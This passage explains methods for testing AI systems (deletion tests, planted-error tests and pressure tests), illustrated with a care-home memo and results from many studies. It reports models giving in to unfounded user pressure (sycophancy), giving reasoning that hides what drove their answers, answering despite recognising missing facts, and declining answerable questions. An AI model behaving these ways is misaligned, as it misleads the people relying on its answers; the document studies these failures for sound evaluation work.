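The leading hypothesis, suggested by Fu and colleagues, is that deletions are hard to find because a deleted line leaves no token for the model's attention mechanism to give weight to. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention to access earlier text. As the model processes each token, it gives a weight to every earlier token and draws more information from those with higher weights.

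They tested this by replacing each deleted line with a marker that read "missing line". Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows where the gaps are and how many there are, which would make the task easier for any reader.

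Fox and colleagues provide more indirect evidence: their judges were much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. Given a faulty note and its clean copy, the best of the eight basic designs scored the faulty one lower in 94% of pairs when the fault was an addition or alteration, but in only 63% when it was an omission (counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%). Changing the wording of the prompt or asking eight times helped little.

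Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note, helped more. Separate calls for the two steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that covered both steps, with room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. This fits the hypothesis, since a written list gives the model something to look for. Both methods still missed most of the omissions.

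This study has limits. The eight basic designs used a single GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off. A Gemini-family model, which could not run entirely without reasoning, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones when given one of the same prompts. The researchers also run a judge of this kind in their own production evaluations.

Omissions may be harder to catch partly for a reason unrelated to attention. A reviewer looking for errors has a fixed amount of text to examine, but one looking for omissions has to think of what might be missing, with no limit on the possibilities. This would make omissions harder for people too. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That suggests the large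 gap is specific to language models, but the task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### Questions that need the missing fact

An omission can also make a question impossible to answer. Suppose the tester asks how many falls a year would go undetected. To make this unanswerable, the tester has to remove both the stated total of 3 and the 60. If only the total is missing, the system can still calculate it from the other two figures, and if only the 60 is missing, the memo still gives the total.

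Researchers have several ways to check that a deletion makes a question unanswerable. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) removes a sentence that contains a number and asks a language model whether the problem is still solvable. If it is, the sentence was redundant. In *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two annotators removed conditions, such as the applicable accounting standard, from finance questions. Each then checked that the other's edited questions still made sense but no longer had a unique answer.

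*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could say which fact they needed. Each problem lacked one necessary fact, and the model chose a question to ask from a list. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many are left. The right question is how many she had at first.

The models of 2024 and early 2025 did well on school mathematics, where OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly 91% of the time. On logic puzzles and planning problems, no model reached 50%. Part of the difficulty was choosing what to ask. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles, but it chose a right question for only 37% of them. Choosing from a list of questions was also easier than reviewing a memo, because the model could see from the list what might be missing.

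A model can recognise that a fact is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognised missing information and how often they declined to answer, by reading both their written reasoning and their final answers. The models they tested declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. After training on such questions, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters recognised the problem in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in 63.6%, so in at least 14% of cases it recognised that information was missing and answered anyway. A tester who reads only the reasoning would overestimate how well the system handles gaps.

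Whether a model mentions a gap also depends on what else is in the question. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added an unsupported statement to the question in word problems. Some statements were useless for the calculation, such as where a person was born. Others supplied a usable figure, such as an invented price. Gemma-4-E2B called the question unanswerable in 85% of cases with the useless statement and 55% with the usable figure. For the larger Gemma-4-26B, the rates were 91% and 79%.

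Using the invented price may be reasonable, because the user stated it and the prompt didn't say to rely only on the original problem. The four models were small, with at most 26 billion parameters. Still, the result is a reason to keep substitute values out of a deletion test. For example, if the tester removes the number of falls but the question mentions that a similar home has 80 a year, the system may use 80 without comment.

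Newer models often recognise unanswerable questions, at least when they can pick "insufficient evidence" as an answer. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite images, included only 12 unanswerable questions and put each one to every model three times. Ten models each chose "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

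Some of the models also declined to answer when the question had an answer. GPT-6 Astra did so in 38.8% of runs on questions that required recognising something in the images, often without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. This is the same problem as listing power failure for every proposal, and the remedy is again to include complete versions in the test.

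Scoring needs more than two categories, because refusing to answer isn't the only acceptable response. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes five responses to a missing fact. If the memo no longer gives the number of falls, the system might:

- invent a number without saying so
- state an assumption, such as 50 falls a year, and calculate from it
- say that it can't answer
- give a conditional answer, such as 5% of however many falls occur
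- ask how many falls there are

The paper ranks asking for the missing information and giving a conditional answer above a plain refusal. This ranking suits the care home too, because the manager can use a conditional answer immediately and can see from a question what to add.

### Removing a reason the system gave

In the fourth task, the tester uses a deletion to check the system's own explanation. Suppose the system reads the full memo, recommends approving the plan with conditions, and says its main reason for not rejecting the plan is that staff can check the rooms during a power cut. If that is true, removing the paragraph about those checks should make the recommendation less favourable, or at least make approval less likely.

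Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. One way to test faithfulness is to add an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing features to prompts. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the features. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, don't always give faithful explanations either.

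In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues instead altered the model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning.

Deleting part of a case can show that a system mentioned something it didn't rely on, while adding a hint can show that it relied on something it didn't mention. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example of the first fault, although it involves a changed case rather than a deletion. A model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and its reasoning treated location as a key feature. Its answer to a changed version of the case suggested that it did not rely much on location. The paper's training method aims to make the reasoning a better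 guide to the model's answers on changed cases. In another example, the trained model said openly that it was deferring to the user's opinion.

ERASER, a benchmark for explanations, reruns the model after removing the passage that supposedly explains its answer. If x is the case, r the passage and a the original answer, the usual measure is comprehensiveness:

c = p(a | x) − p(a | x without r).

A high value means that the answer depended on the passage. A second measure, sufficiency, compares the full case with the passage alone:

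s = p(a | x) − p(a | r).

A value near zero means that the passage alone was enough to produce the answer. For the memo, suppose removing the power-failure paragraph lowers the probability of approval with conditions from 0.90 to 0.84, so c is 0.06. If removing the paragraph on the building's history also lowers that probability by 0.05, the stated reason had almost no effect of its own.

How the tester asks for the reason can change the result. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain an answer by editing the text until the answer would change. Telling the models to pick out the important evidence first made their edits smaller and more like the edits people would make, but less faithful to what drove the models' own answers. A tester should therefore take the reason from the system's ordinary output, without asking it to pick out evidence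 first.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) points to a kind of explanation that is easier to test, in which a model rejects a candidate and states what would have had to be different. The tester can then make that change and ask again. For example, if the care-home system rejects the shortened memo "because there is no plan for a power cut", the tester can restore the missing paragraph and see whether the system still rejects the memo.

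If the answer changes after a deletion, the stated reason may not be the cause. The system may instead be penalising the memo for being incomplete. To separate the two, the tester can replace the paragraph with a statement that the remaining staff could not check the rooms. The memo then still covers power cuts, but the stated reason no longer holds.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reason was false either. A second safeguard may be enough to support the recommendation, as in the earlier standby generator example, so the tester should also remove both safeguards together.

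## Planted-error tests: does the system find a known mistake?

A planted error is a mistake put in the text for the system to find, unlike a deletion, which removes information. In this version of the care-home memo, the manager still reports 60 falls a year at night and a 5% miss rate, but concludes that 0.3 falls a year would go undetected. The memo's own figures give 3 (5% of 60). A reader who trusts the manager would expect one undetected fall about every three years, rather than one every four months.

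### Planting the error

The tester starts by choosing a type of error and a severity. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors concerned numbers, mathematics, citations or general issues, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. A subtle error in the numbers changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract, while the rest of the paper kept 0.34. A clear one changed 4 minutes to 6 in a sentence about a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours. A blatant one divided a whole into parts of 40% and 75%.

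How much an error matters and how hard it is to find are separate questions. In the machine-learning papers, the better systems found an average of 71% of the subtle general issues but only 45% of the clear ones. The subtle issues included typing errors, which hardly matter but are easy to see, while the clear ones included a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results. In the memo, a misspelling of "sensor" would be easier to spot than the 0.3, but the home would learn very little if the system found it.

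The tester also has to decide how far the error spreads. If the memo's summary still says that 3 falls would go undetected, a system can find the mistake by comparing two sentences. If the tester writes 0.3 in both places, the system has to do the arithmetic. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different skills, so the tester should note the choice in the error key. This key records the wrong text, the correct text and the reason.

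Someone other than the tester should then confirm that the error is real. Zubeldia and colleagues created one of their subtle citation errors by deleting "Schechter-like" from "the Schechter-like parametric model introduced in" an earlier paper. The new sentence is vaguer but still true, so a reviewer that ignores it has arguably missed nothing. The program that accepted the edits checked mechanical points, such as whether the paper still compiled, but not whether the new text was wrong.

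The 0.3 could also be correct. If a later page of the memo said that staff would find nine in ten of the falls that the sensors miss, only 0.3 falls a year would remain undetected. The person who confirms the error therefore has to read the whole memo.

The error should also matter. The 0.3 understates the plan's main risk tenfold, whereas few homes would care about 3.1 instead of 3. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) aimed for errors that matter in *FLAWS* by having a language model list each paper's central claims and then plant errors that undermined them. They used papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, and their final set contains 713 edited copies with one error each. Two models planted the errors, so some papers appear twice, once for each model. Graduate-level researchers checked 58 of the errors and accepted 57.

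### Detection, localisation and false alarms

Detection means that a comment identifies the planted error and explains what is wrong. Localisation requires only that the comment point to the right passage. A system can do the second without the first, as these invented comments on the memo show:

| Comment | Localises the error | Detects the error |
|---|---|---|
| "5% of 60 falls is 3, not 0.3" | Yes | Yes |
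| "The estimate of 0.3 undetected falls has no source" | Yes | No |
| "The manager should double-check the arithmetic" | No | No |

The third comment happens to be good advice, but the system could attach it to any memo.

A false alarm is a comment that reports an error where there is none. To count false alarms, the tester runs the system on clean copies, which have no planted error. As in a deletion test, a system could otherwise get a perfect detection rate by objecting to everything. Suppose the tester has 20 memos with 12 figures each, and makes a clean copy and a copy with one wrong figure of each memo. The invented results for three systems are:

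| System | Planted errors detected, of 20 | Clean memos with a false alarm, of 20 | False alarms on clean memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 240 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 |

System A flags every figure as wrong, so it has the best detection rate, but the manager would still have to check all 12 figures in every memo. System B is the most useful of the three unless false alarms do serious harm.

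Even system B's warnings would often be wrong in practice, because half of the memos in the test contain a planted error and far fewer real memos might contain one. Suppose 1 in 20 real memos contains such a mistake. In 1,000 memos, system B would find 40 of the 50 mistakes and raise a false alarm on about 95 of the 950 sound memos, so about 30% of its 135 warnings would be right. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain, since 2 false alarms on 20 sound memos is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. System C raised no false alarms, but its true rate could be as high as 17%.

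Whether false alarms are counted per comment or per paper can change which setup looks better. Zubeldia and colleagues report false alarms as a share of all the comments a system made on clean copies. When they gave GPT-5.5 longer instructions for the machine-learning papers, its false alarms fell from 12 to 9 while its total comments fell from 131 to 69, so its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13%. But false alarms per paper fell from 0.8 to 0.6, so the researchers who wrote the papers would have had fewer wrong comments to deal with.

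A clean copy of a real document may also contain mistakes of its own, so an alarm can be correct. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore had to judge the comments on clean copies one by one. The care-home tester can avoid much of this work by writing a short memo and having several people check it.

The memo's risk score can also help show whether the system used the wrong figure. Suppose the score falls from 40 to 34 after the edit, a larger change than harmless edits produce, and the system's list of concerns doesn't mention the figure. The system has probably accepted the 0.3 and judged the plan safer because of it. If the score stays at 40 and the list still doesn't mention the figure, the system may have worked from the 5% and the 60 and ignored the total. The error would then not affect its recommendation, but the manager would still have a wrong figure in the memo.

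### Matching comments to the error key

A study with hundreds of errors and several systems produces thousands of decisions about whether a comment matches the key, so most researchers automate them. The simplest automatic method compares words. Xi and colleagues asked models to return up to ten excerpts containing errors, with the most important first, and compared each excerpt with the passages in the key. Let x be a passage in the key, y an excerpt, and L(x, y) the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. The similarity is

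S(x, y) = 1 − L(x, y)/max(|x|, |y|),

where |x| and |y| are the lengths in words. The program counts a similarity above 0.5 as a match.

Suppose the key contains the 15-word sentence "At a 5% miss rate, 0.3 of the 60 falls a year would go undetected", and the system returns the last ten words. Five words are missing, so the similarity is 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67, and the excerpt counts as a match. The formula measures localisation, because the excerpt would count as a match even if the system had flagged only the 60 as wrong.

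Xi and colleagues also counted an error as found if a language model judged that an excerpt matched the key. To check the combined method, they asked people to make 285 of the same decisions, two people for each. The two people disagreed on 32. When they agreed, the automatic verdict matched theirs in 246 of 253 cases.

Zubeldia and colleagues had to match free-text reviews to known errors, so they took the majority vote of three language models from different companies. One of the researchers then made the same decisions for one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which system had written each review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, which raised the detection rate for that paper from 31.1% to 34.8%. If other panels also credit too many detections, hand-checking a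 sample of them would be worthwhile.

False alarms are harder to judge than detections because the error key covers only the planted errors. When the models on the panel judged whether a comment matched a planted error, the correlation between any two of them was at least 0.90. When a similar panel judged whether general comments on clean copies were false, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The detection rates in this study are therefore more reliable than the false-alarm rates.

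### How often systems find planted errors

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested systems that write reviews of scientific papers. They found that planting errors in a paper's research logic had no significant effect on the reviews.

Dycke and Gurevych's study covered nearly 150 papers on artificial intelligence and language processing. A language model identified which results supported each conclusion and which conclusions supported each main finding. It then broke one of these links. For example, it lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the result no longer supported the paper's claim about it. In another paper, it added a 7% improvement that the experiments had never shown. In a third, where a method had beaten certain earlier methods, it changed the text to claim that the method "outperforms all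 existing models". The study also included harmless edits for comparison, such as changing American spellings to British ones or moving tables to the end.

They measured whether reviews of the edited papers had lower scores, a smaller share of positive remarks, or more focus on the soundness of the research. They did not look for comments about the planted error, arguing that a reviewer can't mention every problem and might reasonably concentrate on something else, such as a lack of novelty.

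Such averages can hide cases in which the system found the planted error. Suppose a typical review contains 20 remarks, 10 of them positive, and one review in five gains a critical remark about the error. In those reviews, the share of positive remarks falls from 50% to 47.6%. Averaged over all the reviews, it falls by only about half a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in 150 papers.

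A later study of 115 papers from the same dataset suggests that something like this happens. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) counted how often reviews from seven systems listed the planted error as a weakness. The rates ranged from 2% to 27%. The highest came from the researchers' own system, also called ProReviewer, which keeps a log of claims and open questions as it reads. The next highest was 21%. The three systems that used a large general-purpose model without extra training found only 9% to 10% of the exaggerated or otherwise altered findings, but 20% to 27% of the altered conclusions. In some cases, ProReviewer recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review.

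The FLAWS study told the models to look for errors. GPT-5 did best, and 39.1% of the errors appeared in the ten excerpts it selected. The other four models located between 19.8% and 35.2%.

GPT-5 led partly because it returned more excerpts, typically nine compared with four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If we count only the first three excerpts from each model, its lead over Gemini shrinks from 19 percentage points to less than 4. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Litvak, who tested AI reviewers on psychology papers, measured false alarms on clean copies, so we don't know how much of the extra detection came from better judgement.

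The low rates in FLAWS also reflect how the researchers selected the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each planted errors, and the researchers discarded those that the same model judged too easy or could find in a fresh session. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's passed this filter. The score of 39.1% therefore comes only from errors that one strong 2025 model had already missed, and a model would probably find a larger share of the unfiltered errors.

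Zubeldia and colleagues tested newer models and did not filter out the easy errors. They made three edited copies of each paper, with one error of each type in each copy, and kept a fourth copy clean. Some systems received a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others received detailed instructions of about 6,000 words on what to check. These are the results for seven of the twelve configurations, in percent:

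| System and prompt | Errors detected, astrophysics | Errors detected, machine learning | False comments, astrophysics | False comments, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 76.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3 | 81.1 | 3.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5 | 63.9 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3 | 72.2 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7 | 43.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
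| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3 | 51.1 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Two small open models specialised for reviewing or checking papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field. A care home that bought a tool because it was designed for reviewing documents might therefore do much worse than with a general-purpose model.

The researchers built Skepthical themselves. It combines models from three companies and checks calculations with conventional software. Its lead in astrophysics depends on which setup it is compared with. GPT-5.5 with a shorter set of instructions found 68.9% of the errors there, not significantly fewer than Skepthical's 70.6%. But with those instructions, 17.1% of GPT-5.5's comments on clean astrophysics papers were false, about six times Skepthical's rate.

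Because each edited copy contained four errors, this was not strictly a one-change test. A blatant error might draw attention away from a subtle one. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the severity of the other errors in a copy made no measurable difference to detection, but they would have needed copies with a single error to test whether the mere presence of other errors matters. The care-home tester can easily make such copies.

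### Noticing, searching and choosing

A care home could ask a system whether to go ahead with the plan in the faulty memo, ask it to find any errors in the memo, or show it both versions and ask which is sounder. Finding the 0.3 is hardest in the first case, because nothing in the question prompts the system to check the arithmetic. Asking for errors does prompt that check, and showing both versions also reveals where to look, since the two memos differ in only one place.

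Asking a system to look for particular kinds of error can help it find more planted errors, but it can also lead to more false reports. Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a 471-word prompt that mostly named the kinds of error to look for, with brief examples. Compared with the one-sentence request, this prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate from 36.7% to 52.5% in astrophysics and from 43.9% to 65.9% in machine learning. It also raised the share of the model's comments on clean copies that were false, from 1.0% to 19.3% in astrophysics and from 5.9% to 10.9% in machine learning.

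Instructions can also determine whether a system uses its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the same model in Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. On the astrophysics papers, it found 42.2% of the numerical errors with the one-sentence request and 91.1% with the detailed instructions. It wrote 21 substantial scripts with the detailed instructions and none with the short request, although it had the same tools both times. A system may therefore miss an error in a calculation as simple as 60 times 5% because nobody asked it to check.

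*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests in which the system chooses between versions, with 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. In each pair, one proposal describes a real experiment from a well-regarded machine-learning paper, and the other contains a planted flaw, such as tuning one method more than its competitor. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes only 2.0% of the text.

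The models saw each pair of proposals twice, once in each order, and had to pick the sounder one. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs, while random guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually when the original proposal came first. Such comparisons should therefore use both orders, because the position of the faulty version can affect the result.

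In practice, the home would have only one memo. Ebadian and colleagues tested this situation on 1,000 of the pairs by having models score each proposal separately from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original a higher average score than the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs (guessing would give 50%). Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than it had when comparing the proposals directly, with each order counted separately. Success on a pair in one task was only weakly correlated with success on the same pair in the other (0.17 to 0.26). A high score for choosing between versions is therefore weak evidence that a system would find the same flaw in a single document.

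Ebadian and colleagues found that models often recognised the relevant problem but gave it too little weight. Some preferred the flawed proposal because it was more specific or followed common practice in the field. On 896 difficult pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. This suggests that many of their mistakes came from failing to apply knowledge they had.

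Some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 of the 1,858 pairs. From their verdicts, the researchers estimate that 86% of all the pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. In most of the pairs judged invalid, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but did not agree that it made the experiment clearly worse. If a perfect judge preferred the original in half of the invalid pairs, it would score about 93%. On that assumption, invalid pairs would account for about a third of Opus 5's 22-point shortfall.

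The 86% is approximate, because only one person reviewed each pair and the reviewers knew that one version was a tampered copy. The researchers also removed pairs that some of the models found easy, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on all the valid pairs. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A detection rate on planted errors predicts performance on natural ones only if they are about equally hard to find, the condition that Pfleeger attached to Mills's method. Suppose a system finds a share p of planted errors and a share q of natural ones. If the documents contain N natural errors, the system finds qN of them, and Mills's formula estimates the total as

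N̂ = qN/p.

If the system finds 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the home would estimate that its memos contain half as many mistakes as they actually do.

The difficulty of planted errors can depend on which model plants them. In FLAWS, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, which planted none of the errors, located 39.3% of those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28.3% of those planted by GPT-5. GPT-5 may have written harder errors, or it may have filtered out its easy ones more strictly. Neither set was meant to reproduce the mistakes that scientists actually make.

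Some researchers collect natural errors instead. SPOT, which Guijin Son and colleagues presented in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), contains 91 real errors in 83 papers. Xi and colleagues explain that the papers came from a collection of papers that their authors had withdrawn and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. People then identified the errors by hand, so extending such a set takes a lot of work.

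Neither SPOT nor FLAWS is a random sample of the mistakes in scientific papers. SPOT uses natural errors, so it can include only mistakes that somebody noticed, and authors are more likely to withdraw a paper over a serious mistake than a trivial one. It leaves out the unnoticed mistakes, which are the ones a reviewing system would be most useful for finding. FLAWS has nearly the opposite bias, because it kept only errors that a strong model had failed to find.

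If a system found most of the planted errors in FLAWS but few of the real ones in SPOT, its score on planted errors would be a poor guide to at least one set of real errors, but we would not know why. The papers come from different fields and years, and some of SPOT's errors may depend on images or on facts outside the paper. If the two scores also came from different models, the gap might have nothing to do with the errors. The SPOT score would also be less certain, because at a detection rate near 50% the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with SPOT's 91 errors and about 4 points with the 713 in FLAWS.

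Zubeldia and colleagues' results show that the choice of papers can matter a lot even when all the errors are planted. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18.2% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 57.8% of those in machine learning, although the types and severities were the same. A reader with a general knowledge of the field could have caught 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. A different model planted the errors in each field, which may have contributed to the difference. A 40-point gap between SPOT and FLAWS could have similar causes.

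A fairer comparison would test natural and planted errors in versions of the same memo. The tester could collect old memos in which a care home later found and corrected a mistake. The corrected memo would be the clean copy, and the original would contain the natural error. The tester would plant an error of the same type and size in another copy of the corrected memo, then run the same system on all three versions with the same question. If the system finds the natural and planted errors at about the same rate over many memos, the home has some reason to trust a planted-error test for that type of mistake.

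## Pressure tests: does the answer change without new evidence?

A pressure test keeps the facts of the case the same and adds repeated disagreement, a claim of authority, an emotional appeal, a deadline or an incentive, none of which is a reason to change the answer. Suppose the system has recommended approving the care-home plan with conditions, and the home's director replies that the board has already decided to go ahead. The sensors still miss 5% of falls, so the risk score and the concerns should not change, and changing them because of the director's reply would be sycophancy.

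Whether a message gives a reason to change is sometimes a matter of degree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as an ideal standard for how far new information should move a belief. If D means that the plan is dangerous and m is the director's message, then

odds(D given m) = odds(D) × P(m given D) / P(m given not D).

If the director would send the same message whether or not the plan was dangerous, the last ratio is 1 and the system's estimate should not change. But if boards approve 80% of safe plans and 60% of dangerous ones, the ratio is 0.75, and a system that put the chance of danger at 30% should lower it to about 24%. The tester can remove this evidence by having the director add that the board decided before anyone had looked into the sensors.

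### Comparing pressure with a neutral request

The tester records the system's first answer, then continues the conversation with a message that applies pressure and asks for the answer again. Some answers change just because the question is repeated, so the tester also needs a copy of the conversation, identical through the first answer, in which the follow-up only asks again.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this design with eleven commercial models. They stored a model's answer to a question and replayed it with each of nine pressure lines, and also with no pressure line, keeping everything else identical. If rᵢ is the share of replays of question i in which the model abandoned its stored answer after a given line, and cᵢ is the share without the line, the effect of the line over N questions is

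Δ = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − cᵢ).

The subtraction can make a large difference, because on the longer arithmetic problems in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pressure.

"Are you sure?" implies that the answer is wrong. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite an earlier experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers after being asked only that question. A better request would be "Please read the memo again and give your final recommendation." The tester can use this request in every arm and add one sentence of pressure before it in the pressure arms. In another arm, the request can follow an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about which room the board meets in.

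The form of the question also needs to stay the same. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question and changed its wording slightly, one small model gave in 19 percentage points more often and another gave in 8 points less often. Huang and Zhang found that pressure often pushed models towards the word "no", however the question was phrased. A tester who wants a yes-or-no answer about the memo should ask whether to approve the plan in half of the runs and whether to reject it in the other half.

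Pressure also has more effect on answers that were already unsettled. For each of 240 short stories, Huang and Zhang asked each model 21 times whether the narrator had acted wrongly. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories that had clearly divided the model's answers than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. The tester should therefore run each memo many times before applying pressure, and report the memos with divided answers separately.

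### One kind of pressure at a time

A model that resists one kind of pressure may give in easily to another. Some of Huang and Zhang's lines stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering an alternative. Models' rankings on the two kinds were almost uncorrelated (the average correlation was −0.01). A fairly confident opposite opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13, while a mild objection moved them by 5 and 22 points, respectively.

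*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, a 2026 study of legal questions, found a similar mismatch. The model that best resisted users who claimed to be attorneys changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed. Across 6,305 interactions, models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of cases. On four-choice questions, they adopted the wrong answer the user was pushing in 49.6% of cases. These are total rates, so they include any answers that would also have changed after a neutral request.

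A small difference in wording can make a test measure the wrong thing. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, found more sycophancy when users objected before the model answered than when they objected afterwards, and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the early objection named an alternative answer and the late one did not. They added a late objection that names an answer and tested small open models under five conditions. Models followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the objection named an answer. When both objections named one, models gave in less to the early objection in three of the five conditions, the reverse of SycEval's result.

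The same problem affects tests that increase the pressure step by step. SycEval's four levels are a bare objection, a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. The last two look like evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response may be trusting a false source rather than yielding to insistence. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also changes the kind of pressure at its highest level, where the user attributes the false claim to a doctor named in the patient's record.

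Plainly asserting a wrong answer can change more of a model's answers than appealing to authority. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, plain assertion changed 57.9% of answers on average, compared with 45.1% for appeals to authority and 39.8% for social pressure. An objection with no content can sometimes produce more sycophancy than a stated wrong opinion. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 38.6% with an empty objection and 32.8% with a wrong opinion, although the empty objection produced the lowest rate for two small models.

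A tester can raise the strength of the pressure without changing its kind by having the director repeat the same sentence once, twice or four times. Each conversation needs a neutral counterpart with the same number of messages. The tester can then analyse the results with the trend statistics from dose tests.

### Right and wrong first answers

A flip rate gives the same weight to a system that abandons a correct answer and one that corrects a mistake. For any question with a known answer, the tester should keep four combinations apart. For example, the tester might ask how many falls a year would go undetected if the sensors miss 5% of 60 falls:

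| First answer | The director insists on | Direction of the push | Sound final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 0.3 | Away from the truth | 3 |
| 3 (right) | 3 | Towards the truth | 3 |
| 0.3 (wrong) | 3 | Towards the truth | 3, after recalculating |
| 0.3 (wrong) | 30 | Away from the truth | 3, after recalculating |

An objection that offers no evidence can still help a system that has made a mistake, if it leads the system to check its work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited in this way on Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems. It wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without pressure, but in 70% to 91% of its replies to four of the six polite pressure lines. After the fairly confident opinion, it abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it replied to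 that opinion without showing a calculation, it abandoned its answer 98% of the time.

In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) pushed models towards a wrong answer whether or not their first answer was right. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 adopted the user's suggestion in 48 of 82 cases (59%) when its first answer was right and in 110 of 116 cases (95%) when it was wrong. The combined rate of 80% is misleading because it also depends on how often the model answered correctly at first. OpenAI's o3 was right at first on 161 of the same 198 questions. If GPT-4.1 had been right that often and adopted the suggestion at the same two rates, its combined rate would have been about 65%.

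### Steady or stubborn

A system that never changes its answer would pass every test in which the user pushes it to abandon a correct answer. To catch this, the tester adds cases with new evidence that should change the answer.

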